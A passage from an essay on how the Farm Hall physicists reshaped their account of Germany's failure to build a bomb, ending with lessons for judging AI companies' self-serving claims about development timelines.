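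The German physicists held at Farm Hall disagreed about why they had not built a bomb. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) quotes Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker as saying that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win the war. Erich Bagge replied that it was absurd for Weizsäcker to say he had not wanted success, and that even if this was true of Weizsäcker, it was not true of them all. Karl Wirtz thought everything would have been all right if they had started properly in 1939 and gone all out. Weizsäcker was therefore imagining a different counterfactual, with more willing physicists, from Wirtz's earlier and more determined effort.

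On 8 August the ten agreed on a memorandum stating that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. Max von Laue, the only one who had not worked on the project, later called the group's account the *Lesart* (version or interpretation). According to the fuller form of this account, the physicists had wanted only a peaceful reactor. The journalist Robert Jungk went further and claimed that they had deliberately kept the bomb from Hitler, in a 1956 bestseller based partly on interviews with Heisenberg and Weizsäcker. He later admitted that he had been misled.

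The account changed in a way that suited the physicists. After the war they had reason to deny both that they had failed at physics and that they had tried to arm Hitler, and saying they had chosen to build only a reactor let them deny both. The clearest example of someone altering the record is Bagge's diary, which he and a colleague published in 1957 in a version edited to suggest that they had never thought seriously about building a bomb. In the original, Bagge complained that some of Germany's best physicists had done nothing to help separate uranium-235, the form of uranium needed for a bomb.

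But the memorandum was partly true. The historian Mark Walker concluded from wartime records that German officials and scientists had thought a bomb would take too long to be useful in a war they expected to win quickly. He also concluded that they did not conspire to keep it from Hitler. When the British government released the Farm Hall transcripts in 1992, most historians thought the transcripts supported him.

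Others read the same pages differently. Thomas Powers argued that Heisenberg had denied Hitler the bomb, while Paul Lawrence Rose thought him morally equivalent to the worst Nazis. The German physicist Manfred Popp argued in 2016 that the Germans had not known how to build a bomb. Gottstein, who is more sympathetic to Heisenberg, writes that by 1941 Heisenberg thought a bomb was possible in principle but that Germany, and probably its enemies, could not build one during the war. Holloway describes an intermediate view, that Heisenberg was not eager enough to work out what a bomb would require.

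The physicists' disbelief on 6 August is evidence against the idea that they knew how to make a bomb quickly and refused. It does not show whether they had misunderstood the physics or only thought the engineering too difficult, because either would have left them astonished. Their quarrel also makes it hard to believe Bagge's 1994 claim that German physicists never discussed building a bomb during the war.

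The transcripts have gaps too. The Allies transcribed only what seemed important, mostly technical talk, and then reused the discs. Most of the conversations survive only in English translation. The physicists also already knew that the Americans had succeeded, so hindsight could have influenced what they said. Better evidence of what they believed during the war comes from 1942, when the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg what resources he needed. Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the physicists were not serious. Heisenberg's answer has several possible explanations, but it is not consistent with a determined attempt to build a bomb.

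### From bomb projects to AI companies

Self-interest affected the stories people told about the bomb more consistently than it affected their estimates of time. Sudoplatov's memoir and Bagge's edited diary both favoured their authors, and records from the time contradicted both. Khariton and Barkovsky each conceded something to the other side. A low estimate from an AI developer is therefore not necessarily too low just because it is convenient.

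The most useful records showed what people requested and when materials arrived. The request for 400 people shows how little urgency the Soviet project had before Hiroshima, and the plutonium deliveries limited how early any design could have been tested. For AI, the closest equivalents are chip orders and launch schedules. The emails made public through Musk's lawsuit reveal more about motives than about these constraints.

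More than 40 years after the Soviet test, when the dates were known and many of the participants were willing to talk, the best estimate of the time saved still ranged from 16 to 40 months. Some of the uncertainty remains because archives cannot show how quickly able physicists would have solved a problem that somebody had already solved for them.

These are only two cases, and we can check them because the Soviet Union collapsed and the Allies secretly recorded conversations in a house. Insiders on projects whose records remain closed may have been more honest or less. Both cases were also secret state programmes during wartime or its aftermath, and Stalin could order the Soviet one to continue almost regardless of what it required. AI companies need investors and customers, and they learn from one another openly through papers, products and recruitment, so it is harder to distinguish what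 a company took from a rival and what it would have worked out itself.

The Soviet estimates also concern how much sooner a second country built something that already existed. AGI does not exist yet, so nobody can use a proven design to estimate how long another laboratory would have needed to find it. A closer parallel to the Soviet case would be how much longer Google would have taken to release a chatbot if OpenAI had not shown that the public wanted one.
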